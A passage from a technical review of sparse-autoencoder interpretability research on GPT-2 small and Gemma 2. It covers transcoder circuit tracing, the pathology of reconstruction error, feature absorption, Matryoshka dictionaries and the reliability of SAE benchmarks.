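The MLPs do the comparison in the greater-than circuit, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders, which they trained themselves. With attention held fixed, the contribution of one latent to a later one at the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the earlier latent's value, *d*<sub>i</sub> is its decoder direction and *e*<sub>j</sub> is the later latent's encoder direction. Only *z*<sub>i</sub> depends on the prompt. The term in brackets comes straight from the weights, so it describes a connection that holds for any text. A similar calculation follows contributions through attention heads, and the same approach underlies the later attribution graphs.

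They first traced a single greater-than prompt. The strongest contributions came from latents in the layer 10 transcoder, which received their input through head 9.1, in agreement with Hanna and colleagues. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the layer 10 latents whose values varied most. The strongest inputs to these latents through head 9.1 came from first-layer latents for two-digit numbers, and this was also true when they used only the weights. Two-digit numbers make up just 100 of more than 50,000 vocabulary tokens, so this match is unlikely to be chance.

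The latents also suggested a simple way layer 10 might contribute. Each of the most variable latents fires on start years in a certain range and raises the scores of the years that follow. Together, a few of them give approximately the right cutoff for any start year.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder latents gave a shorter description than neurons. They kept only the *k* most variable latents of the transcoder, or the *k* most variable neurons of the original MLP. The latents gave a higher probability difference for every *k* below 24, and a handful recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th latent, number 5315, sharply reduced performance. They suggested this might be because the latent raises the scores of all years about equally, but an equal boost would not by itself change the balance between earlier and later years. Even with all its latents, the transcoder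 performed worse than the original MLP.

The transcoders confirmed the circuit's main route and described one MLP more compactly, but they did not correct the circuit. Because the latents only approximate the MLP, the neat division into ranges of years might partly result from the transcoder's training.

In the same paper, the researchers also ran nine blind case studies, which avoided the danger of finding only what earlier work had led them to expect. They picked random latents from the layer 8 transcoder and tried to work out what each responded to without reading any of the text on which it fired. For latent 355, they traced contributions from first-layer latents for semicolons, years and an opening bracket, and from a later latent for surnames. They guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons in citations with several authors and dates, then checked the examples on which it fired most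 strongly and found that the guess was correct.

### An audit of the model's failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used Bloom's layer 8 dictionary to look for latents that fire differently when GPT-2 small gets IOI prompts wrong. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. The model answered 239 correctly (79.7%). For each prompt, they averaged each of the 24,576 latents over the last three tokens, then compared the 61 failures with the successes.

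After correction for the number of tests, 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes. Latent 17,491 ranked first, with an average value of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its Neuronpedia label includes "cryptographic keys". The latent was more active on failures because one of the eight objects was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object but on only 19 of the other 255.

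Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks on one possible explanation, that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

- They removed the latent's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a loss of one correct answer.
- They trained classifiers to predict failure. Success was measured by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The 100 latents that differed most reached 0.927, no better than the 0.929 from the raw activations without any dictionary.
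- They repeated the study with five random seeds, each producing a new set of prompts. The failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but latent 17,491 came first only once. Latent 7536 came first twice, and 10960 and 19149 once each.

The third check is less damaging than it looks, because all three rivals were already among the top five in the original run, with nearly the same effect size. Several latents evidently accompany the same failures, and small differences between samples change their ranking. This may also be why removing one of them had no effect. As the paper acknowledges, the ablation rules out only the simplest causal explanation, since the cause might involve several latents or an earlier layer.

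A bigger problem is that the audit can count a prompt as a failure even when the model prefers the right name to the repeated one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and required the first word to be the right name. They describe the resulting 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in the original paper is the share of prompts on which the right name got a higher probability than the repeated one. The same paper gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, so other words account for about half. For example, the model might continue "John gave the keys to" with "the", which is ordinary English, and the audit would score this as a failure even if the model strongly preferred Mary to John. The effect of "the keys" on the model's output is real, but it may have nothing to do with the IOI circuit.

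The audit also traces its eight objects to Wang and colleagues' lists and warns that the field has wrongly treated these objects as interchangeable. Wang and colleagues describe a hand-made list of 20 one-token words for places and objects, and their templates put "a" before the object, which doesn't suit "keys", so the warning may not apply to their prompts.

Several latents fired more on successes. For example, latent 10,036, labelled as relating to granting or offering something, averaged 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi cautiously presented this as slight support for the name mover account. However, they read the activations at the input to layer 8, before any name mover has acted, so the latent can show at most that the model has detected a sentence about giving.

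### The task mattered more than the dictionary

Two of these three studies clearly add to knowledge of GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues' work depended on the position signal being real, and it replaced a specific guess with a better-supported answer. Dunefsky and colleagues' analysis should have revealed it if layer 10 played no part in comparing years. The weekday studies did something similar for the shape of a representation, but these two studies make claims about what the model computes and support them with experiments on GPT-2 small itself. The third study, the audit, uses the circuit mainly to justify its choice of layer, and its numbers would be the same even if Wang and colleagues had been wrong about every head.

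Shared dictionaries contributed little to these findings. Both studies that advanced the older accounts trained their own dictionaries, and the study that reused Bloom's weights revealed the least about the circuits. Bloom's dictionaries cover the residual stream, so they can't break a latent down by attention head or replace an MLP. Training new dictionaries for such a small model took one night. Shared infrastructure did help. Kissane and colleagues thank Johnny Lin for adding their dictionaries to Neuronpedia, which sped up their interpretation of the IOI latents.

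The studies shared a task with standard prompts, a way of scoring it and a numbered set of components. Heads and MLPs belong to the model, so "head 9.1" refers to the same component in every study, whereas latent 5315 exists in a single transcoder. Hanna and colleagues found that head 9.1 supplies the start year for the greater-than comparison, and Dunefsky and colleagues traced two-digit numbers through it. Kissane and colleagues used their layer 9 dictionary to link the same head to latents that continue sequences of numbers and dates. The three descriptions are consistent, even though the two dictionary studies had no latents in common.

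Researchers also reuse familiar tasks, and GPT-2 small itself, because they are convenient. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose IOI partly because it is easy to score and others had already analysed it. The circuit is now so well known that AI systems can describe it from memory, so it is a poor test of whether they can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that outlines the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the circuit paper's authors were at Redwood Research. It also gives 5.8 as a standard induction head, whereas Wang and colleagues' main example in that layer is 5.5.

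## What the GPT-2 small dictionaries leave out

When Kissane and colleagues tested their latents on GPT-2 small, they left the dictionary's reconstruction error in place. That error is also part of the model's state, and studying only the latents can't reveal what it contains. Between March and September 2024, four reports examined how GPT-2 small responds to such errors and to other changes in its activations, and the later reports corrected some of the earlier conclusions.

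### Why the size of an error is not enough

The error in the toy case from the first section was (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), which has a length of 0.24. If a later layer used only the second number, this error would shift its input by 0.2. An error of the same length in only the first number would not affect that layer.

The reconstruction term in the training loss and the share of variance explained both measure the error only by its length. The share of variance explained is 1 minus the error's variance divided by the activations' variance, so it can rise without any improvement in the dictionary if the activations vary more. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log and so a weak source, reports this happening in middle layers as scale increased, while the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well.

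A more direct test is to put the reconstruction into the running model and see how much its predictions change. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where *P*(*t*) is the model's original probability for next token *t* and *Q*(*t*) is its probability after the replacement. It is zero if the predictions are identical. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, counts only the probability of the token that actually came next.

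### Worse than random

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) ran this test on Bloom's dictionaries with 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by average KL divergence. For another group's dictionaries, trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

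Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it wasn't caused by errors adding up across tokens. Its size varied a great deal. At one token position in layer 6, many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average of 500 random changes, and many others did much more.

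The result suggested that the dictionaries systematically miss things the model needs. But Gurnee also listed the possibility that random points are a poor comparison, and several commenters suspected the same. In 768 dimensions, a random change typically moves the activation along any given direction by only 1/√768 of the change's length, or about 4%. If the model's output depends on relatively few directions, a random change will barely affect it. One commenter took the result as tentative evidence for the dictionaries, since an error made of real features should disturb the model more than noise does.

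The dictionaries probably miss a token's position in the text. Bloom's layer 0 dictionary receives only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. In the discussion of *Examining language model performance with reconstructed activations* (Anders and Bloom, 2024), one participant attributed most of that dictionary's error to position. Gurnee estimated that reconstructing position accurately would take about 20 active features, but Bloom's first dictionary averages about 12 active latents in total. The same participant doubted that position explained the error in later layers, where activations are at least ten times larger.

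### A fairer comparison

*Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) studied GPT-2 small's sensitivity to changes in its activations without using a dictionary. Under theories of superposition, overlapping features constantly interfere with one another, so a model should suppress small amounts of noise. To test this, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed activations near the start of the model in various directions and observed how the output changed.

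Heimersheim and Mendel found a plateau around real activations, where small pushes hardly changed the output. They found no plateau around artificial activations, which they drew at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones so that both varied most along the same directions. Pushing a real activation toward another real one also changed the output sooner than pushing it toward an artificial one, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of real features. Purely random directions, like those in Gurnee's comparison, had much weaker effects, and Heimersheim and Mendel rejected them as a baseline.

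Their own baseline also had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified two months later. A push toward a target follows the direction

$$d \propto x_{target} - x_{base}$$

which includes subtracting the original activation. Part of the effect therefore comes from erasing what was there. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the effects at layer 6 became weaker. Real and artificial activations now gave nearly the same result. The apparent sensitivity to real features had depended on the subtraction, even though both sides of the original comparison included it. Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, added a note to the earlier report saying that he was less confident in that finding.

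Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. They confirmed the gap between reconstructions and purely random points, but changes along their new directions had effects much closer to those of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two effects were about equal for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. They did not explain why the match was worse at some other layers.

So the errors are not unusually harmful for their size, at least at layer 6. The correction weakens the inference that something peculiar to dictionary training made the errors so damaging, but it doesn't reduce the rise in loss that Bloom reported.

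The same study pushed activations along the decoder directions of individual latents that were inactive in the text. This always had more effect than a purely random push. Against the fairer baseline, the result depended on the dictionary, and latents from sparser dictionaries had more effect. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the strongest effects from Apollo Research's end-to-end dictionaries, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation itself. Latents from these dictionaries had no more effect than ordinary ones, perhaps because their directions are more evenly spread through the space.

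### Activations assembled from latents

If latents are the parts of an activation, it should be possible to build a realistic activation from them. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this with Bloom's dictionaries at layer 1 in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They wanted to know whether an activation is just a "bag of latents", in which any combination works, or whether only certain combinations do.

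They replaced each active latent in a real activation with another latent but kept the original value. In one version, the new latents fired about as often as the old ones. A "structured" version also matched the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then pushed real activations toward these synthetic ones in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the model's final state changed fastest.

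| Target of the push | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real targets (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that the relationships between latents matter, but the structured targets were also closer to the starting points than the frequency-matched ones, so the change could have come sooner for that reason alone. When they made each step a fixed fraction of the distance, the difference score was 0.22 for structured latents and 0.27 for frequency-matched ones. Latents picked at random did better than either, at 0.19. They claim the reverse in the text, but their figures give little reason to reject the bag of latents once distance is equal. Every push also included the subtraction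 that Lee and Heimersheim had criticised.

Their plateau test, which started from the synthetic activations and moved toward random points, is better evidence. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, structured ones had plateaus no flatter than those of random points, and frequency-matched ones had the least flat. A separate check indicated that reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around activations made by adding or removing a few latents. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all the latents, so they didn't test that exact prediction, but they showed that plausible latents at plausible values are not enough to make an activation that the model responds to as it does to a real one. They tested one layer, on prompts of ten tokens.

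*Activation plateaus* (2025) replicated the plateaus themselves in GPT-2 Large, where they sharpen gradually from layer to layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated them, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. These results explain the plateaus better, but they come from a different model and don't involve dictionaries.

### Countries and continents

These experiments measured changes in predictions, but not what the model had lost. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) compared four public dictionaries on specific knowledge, the country and continent of a city. The dictionaries were OpenAI's, Bloom's and two end-to-end ones from Apollo Research.

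They swapped part of a city's representation for another city's. If some latents encode only the country, then setting those latents in a prompt about Paris to their values for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. For each dictionary, they trained a mask to choose which latents to swap. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the country and one for leaving the continent unchanged. They also ran the test in the other direction, with similar results.

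They trained the same kind of mask on "neurons" (here the 768 numbers of the residual stream) as a lower point of comparison. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) as the upper one. DAS learns from examples of the desired answers how to rotate the activation so that country and continent are in separate coordinates.

| Units swapped | Score, layer 1 | Countries still known from reconstruction, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Countries still known from reconstruction, layer 5 |
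|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 100% | 94 | 100% |
| Neurons | 71 | 100% | 73 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 73 | 95% | 70 | 88% |
| Bloom | 43 | 56% | 64 | 77% |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 54 | 67% | 44 | 84% |
| Apollo, end-to-end with later layers | 59 | 1% | 44 | 83% |

Only OpenAI's dictionary did about as well as the neurons, which themselves separated country from continent poorly. At layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89% of the numbers, after which the country was right 96% of the time but the continent only 46%. This is close to replacing the whole city, which preserves the continent only when both cities share one. OpenAI's latents scored 95% and 51%. The DAS scores show that these layers contain a much cleaner separation, which the dictionaries failed to find.

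Chaudhary and Geiger concluded that country and continent are even more entangled in Bloom's and Apollo's latents than in neurons. The score doesn't quite establish this, because a dictionary can also score badly by losing the knowledge. At layer 1, Bloom's reconstructions kept only 56% of the countries before any swap. It is also hard to explain why swapping the second Apollo dictionary's layer 1 latents produced the right country 86% of the time when its reconstructions kept 1% of the countries.

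The layer 5 results illustrate that the size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to what information is lost. The Apollo dictionaries had about two and a half times the squared error of Bloom's there, but their reconstructions preserved slightly more information about which country a city is in. The evidence is narrow, since only 40 cities had one-token names and were familiar enough to GPT-2 small. Later studies on Gemma 2 compared dictionaries with probes and other simple methods on many more tasks.

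### From GPT-2 small to Gemma 2

Researchers studying GPT-2 small mostly treated the error as a single quantity and measured its effects. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divided the error into parts, using Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. It built on an observation by Gao and colleagues that widening a dictionary reduces its error only down to a floor above zero.

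They tried to predict each dictionary's error from the original activation with a linear map *B*, which splits the activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + r$$

*x̂* is the reconstruction, *Bx* is the linear error and *r* is the nonlinear error that remains. They fitted *B* on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. *B* predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The error's size was easier to predict, and a linear probe usually explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Wider dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones.

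In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew wider, but the nonlinear error stayed about constant at a given L0. Engels and colleagues suggested that the linear error consists largely of features that a wider dictionary would learn, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the dictionary's own inaccuracies. If so, widening the dictionary will not be enough to eliminate the nonlinear error. At the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, so this limit may not be universal.

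To test the distinction, they trained new dictionaries on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automatic test. These differences are in the predicted direction but small. Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise. A better method of choosing latent values reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

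The paper states that Gurnee's effect "disappears" with a better baseline, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim's result across layers supports. None of the paper's measurements depends on this claim. It makes more use of Giglemiani and colleagues' work. An attempt to imitate the error with sums of random vectors failed, and Engels and colleagues thought this might be because the sums lacked the structure found among latents. An imitation they built from real dictionary outputs worked.

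### Knowledge of the model or of the instrument

The replies to Gurnee meet the test for cumulative work better than most studies in the earlier sections. They used the same model and, in two cases, the same dictionaries, and one overturned part of its predecessor. Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's measurement and would have found out if it was wrong.

Most of what these studies accumulated concerns the dictionaries and how to judge them. The four dictionaries in Chaudhary and Geiger's test got very different scores on the same unchanged model, so those scores can't be facts about GPT-2 small. The claims about the model itself, such as the plateaus and the separate directions for country and continent, came from experiments that needed no dictionary. The dark-matter study moved to new models without weakening its argument because its subject was the method. None of these studies examines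 what a particular latent means, so they won't help a reader interpret one in Bloom's dictionaries on Neuronpedia. They do give that reader a reason to ask what else was in the activation when the latent fired.

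## First-letter spelling in Gemma 2 and the discovery of absorption

The GPT-2 small studies of reconstruction error examined what a dictionary leaves out of an activation. But even a dictionary that reconstructs an activation perfectly can mislead anyone who reads its latents one at a time. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered such a failure while using Gemma Scope to study how Gemma 2 2B represents a word's first letter.

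Gemma processes the word "short" as a single token, not as a series of letters, so it has to learn during training that this token begins with S. Spelling is useful to researchers because anyone can check the right answer for every word. This lets them count the words on which a latent should fire but doesn't, and a dashboard of top-activating texts can't show those misses.

### Matching latents to letters

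Chanin and colleagues used prompts that list a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with a new word whose first letter the model has to give. Gemma 2 2B identifies first letters well for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the final word and trained a probe for each of the 26 letters, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. For each letter, they searched all the Gemma Scope residual stream dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, was clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

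They graded each latent as a classifier for its letter with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the latent fires on every word starting with that letter and on no others. No dictionary's latents did as well on average as the probes. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, while at a high L0 they missed few but fired on many wrong ones. The average score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 also depended on the letter.

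The missed words needed explaining, because the probes classified many of them correctly from the same activations.

### The latent that missed "short"

The main example comes from a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds specifically to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

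Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the activation of "short" as latent 6510 adds to the activations of other words.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model's answer depended on the S component of latent 1085. They set one latent at a time to zero, left the reconstruction error in place, and measured the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 changed this score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the score did not change significantly, so the effect came from the S component.

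Gemma therefore does represent "short" as a word that begins with S, but latent 6510 does not capture every case of that property. A more specific latent captures the case of "short" instead, an effect that Chanin and colleagues named absorption.

### Why training favours absorption

To see the incentive, suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for "begins with S" and the second for the word "short". "Sand" is then (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has one latent for each number. An alternative dictionary changes the first latent's encoder direction from (1, 0) to (1, −1) and the second latent's decoder direction from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

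| Dictionary | Latent values on "sand" | Latent values on "short" | Reconstruction of "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1) |
| With absorption | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the second dictionary needs only one active latent for "short". Gemma Scope's training loss adds λ for each active latent, so absorption lowers the loss by λ every time "short" occurs.

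Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for older dictionaries, which penalise the sum of the latent values. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The average penalty from the two latents is proportional to

$$p_{both}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{parent}$$

where *p*<sub>both</sub> is the share of inputs with both properties and *p*<sub>parent</sub> is the share with only the general one. In their toy data, the general property occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The penalty falls from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. The proof allows the second decoder direction to become longer than 1. Standard dictionaries fix that length at 1, so the second latent would have to fire at √2, or about 1.41, but this is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents.

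When they trained small dictionaries on such data, absorption appeared as predicted, and it disappeared when the properties occurred independently. When the general property varied in strength, its latent sometimes still fired weakly on the shared inputs, which they called partial absorption. The argument extends beyond spelling to any case where one property implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

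### Rates by width and L0

To measure absorption across Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latent or latents for each letter. They allowed for more than one because a letter can split between latents, for example into upper and lower case. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. Such a word counted as absorbed if one other latent had some similarity to the probe and an estimated ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is

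$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words absorbed}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It varied greatly between letters but had no clear trend across layers. Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes the letter latents fire on more wrong words, so choosing a different released dictionary replaces one error with another. Every dictionary in the study had some absorption, including ones the researchers trained themselves for the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

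These rates are probably too low, because the definition excludes partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. The definition also can't be used beyond layer 17. By about layer 18, attention has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so ablating anything at the word no longer affects that answer.

### From a finding to a benchmark

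Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made absorption one of eight standard measures of dictionary quality. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of the smaller Pythia-160M, then applied the measures to these and to some dictionaries from Gemma Scope. To test whether latents separate related facts, such as a city's country and language, they chose latents with the kind of mask that Chaudhary and Geiger had used on GPT-2 small.

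To cover all layers, they replaced the ablation step with a calculation. If *M* is what the main latents contribute along the probe's direction and *A* is what other latents contribute along it, the score for a word is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

A word scores 0.75 if the main latents contribute 1 and other latents contribute 3, and 0 if the main latents account for the whole letter signal. SAEBench's version captures partial and shared absorption. However, at the published settings, any other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small the contribution, so accidental overlaps between directions can raise the score. Because of these differences, SAEBench scores aren't comparable with the original rates.

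Absorption still decreased at higher L0 and increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with one exception discussed below. Over the same range, labels written by a language model became better at predicting where latents fire. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), which uses pairs of contrasting stories instead of labels, also rated wider dictionaries as more interpretable.

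These results are compatible, because a latent can have a clear meaning where it fires and still miss some words. SAEBench's label test uses 14 passages per latent, ten chosen at random, so it would seldom include a word the latent misses. A wide dictionary therefore suits a researcher who wants latents with clear labels, but not one who needs a latent to catch every instance of something.

### Nested dictionaries

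The exception was a design called the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries whose first latents also have to work as smaller dictionaries on their own. Their largest ones for Gemma 2 2B have 65,536 latents, and the nested sizes are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Leaving aside a small extra term, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all five sizes:

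$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where *x̂*<sub>m</sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for S. If that latent fires on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. With absorption, the latent doesn't fire, so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The full dictionary is exact either way. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it adds 1 to the squared error. This protects against absorption only if the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both join at the same size, every dictionary contains both or neither, and the original incentive for absorption returns.

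Bussmann and colleagues confirmed the effect on toy data modelled on Chanin and colleagues' data. They then compared Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma with the designs in SAEBench, using the same training data in the same order. BatchTopK, the closest ordinary design, keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens.

| Measure at L0 of 40, layer 12 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
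| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training with five nested sizes also took about 50% longer. Despite their slightly worse reconstruction, Matryoshka dictionaries raised the model's loss by an amount comparable to other designs at higher L0. In SAEBench, they did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values, but often lost their lead above an L0 of 200.

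*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) later extended Bussmann and colleagues' code to test a different design on artificial data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. In its release announcement, the company says this technique helps dictionaries detect more useful concepts and "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". It doesn't specify the flaws, but absorption is very likely among them, since Bussmann and colleagues designed the method largely to reduce it. The discovery of absorption using the first release thus probably influenced how Google DeepMind trained the second.

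### Doubts about the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of SAEBench's measures. One test repeated each measurement five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds. Another used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well each dictionary recovered them. A third tracked the scores of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries during their training.

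Two measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed badly. SCR starts with a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, and tests whether ablating a few latents removes the confusion. TPP tests whether ablating the latents for one category leaves probes for other categories unharmed. With 500 latents ablated, dictionaries scored lower on both measures as training went on. At SCR's standard setting, a perfect dictionary also scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advised researchers to stop using both measures.

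This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, because Bussmann and colleagues had cited the dictionaries' large leads on SCR and TPP as evidence that their latents separate concepts better. Chanin left the absorption measure out of the audit, reasoning that it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to grade overall quality. The audit therefore doesn't challenge the drop from 0.49 to 0.05, and random variation is unlikely to explain a drop that large. However, the audit also did not test the measure's reliability.

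The audit also casts doubt on using SAEBench to compare similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of nested levels, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. SAEBench may be adequate for showing that nesting reduces absorption, but it is a poor guide to how many levels to use.

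### What this revealed about Gemma's spelling

Chanin and colleagues found that a simple probe can read a word's first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations. For the word "short", at least, the model's answer depends on the direction the probe found. In a patching experiment on a sample prompt, the letter information moved to the end of the prompt around layer 18. The researchers could also change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. This often worked with the best dictionaries in layers 7 to 9, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may be part of the reason, because switching off the main latent has no effect if another latent carries the letter. The edits also worked less well with the wider dictionaries, which have more absorption.

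None of this explains how the model gets from a token to its first letter, or how it spells the rest of the word. The follow-up studies didn't pursue those questions and instead used first letters as known correct answers for evaluating dictionaries, much as researchers had used IOI as a familiar task on GPT-2 small.

One finding about Gemma did affect later work. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation step from their measure because information about the first letter moves away from the word's position partway through the model. They also found that several measures, including absorption, behaved differently on Pythia-160M, and suggested that the smaller model represents concepts like spelling less robustly. The grading method evidently depends on the model having learned to spell.

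The claim about dictionaries has much more support. Researchers have proved that absorption occurs in a simple case, measured it in a second way, confirmed it in newly trained dictionaries and found a method that reduces it. This support is less independent than the number of papers suggests because Chanin and Bloom worked on both the original study and SAEBench, and Karvonen and Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper.

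Matryoshka dictionaries, the remedy for absorption, are available for only parts of Gemma 2. SAEBench includes them for layer 12 of the 2B model, but Gemma Scope 2 covers only Gemma 3. In the original layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 still doesn't fire on "short".

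## How Gemma 2 tells known from unknown names

The only way to find out which names a model can recall facts about is to question it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) questioned Gemma 2 about tens of thousands of names of people, films and other entities. They then searched Gemma Scope for latents that fire mainly on the known names or mainly on the unknown ones. They hoped to learn why a chat model sometimes responds that it has no information about someone and at other times makes up an answer.

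### Sorting names by what the model can answer

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. For each name, they also took attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist. They then had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".

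Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledged that the rule misclassifies some names, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of an unfamiliar name, or recognize a film without knowing the attributes they asked about.

They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, where the model has read the whole name. For each latent *j*, they subtracted the share of known names on which it fires from the share of unknown names:

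$$s_j = f_j^{\,unknown} - f_j^{\,known}$$

If a latent fires on 60% of unknown players and 10% of known ones, for example, its score for detecting unknown players is 0.50. Reversing the sign gives its score for detecting known players, −0.50.

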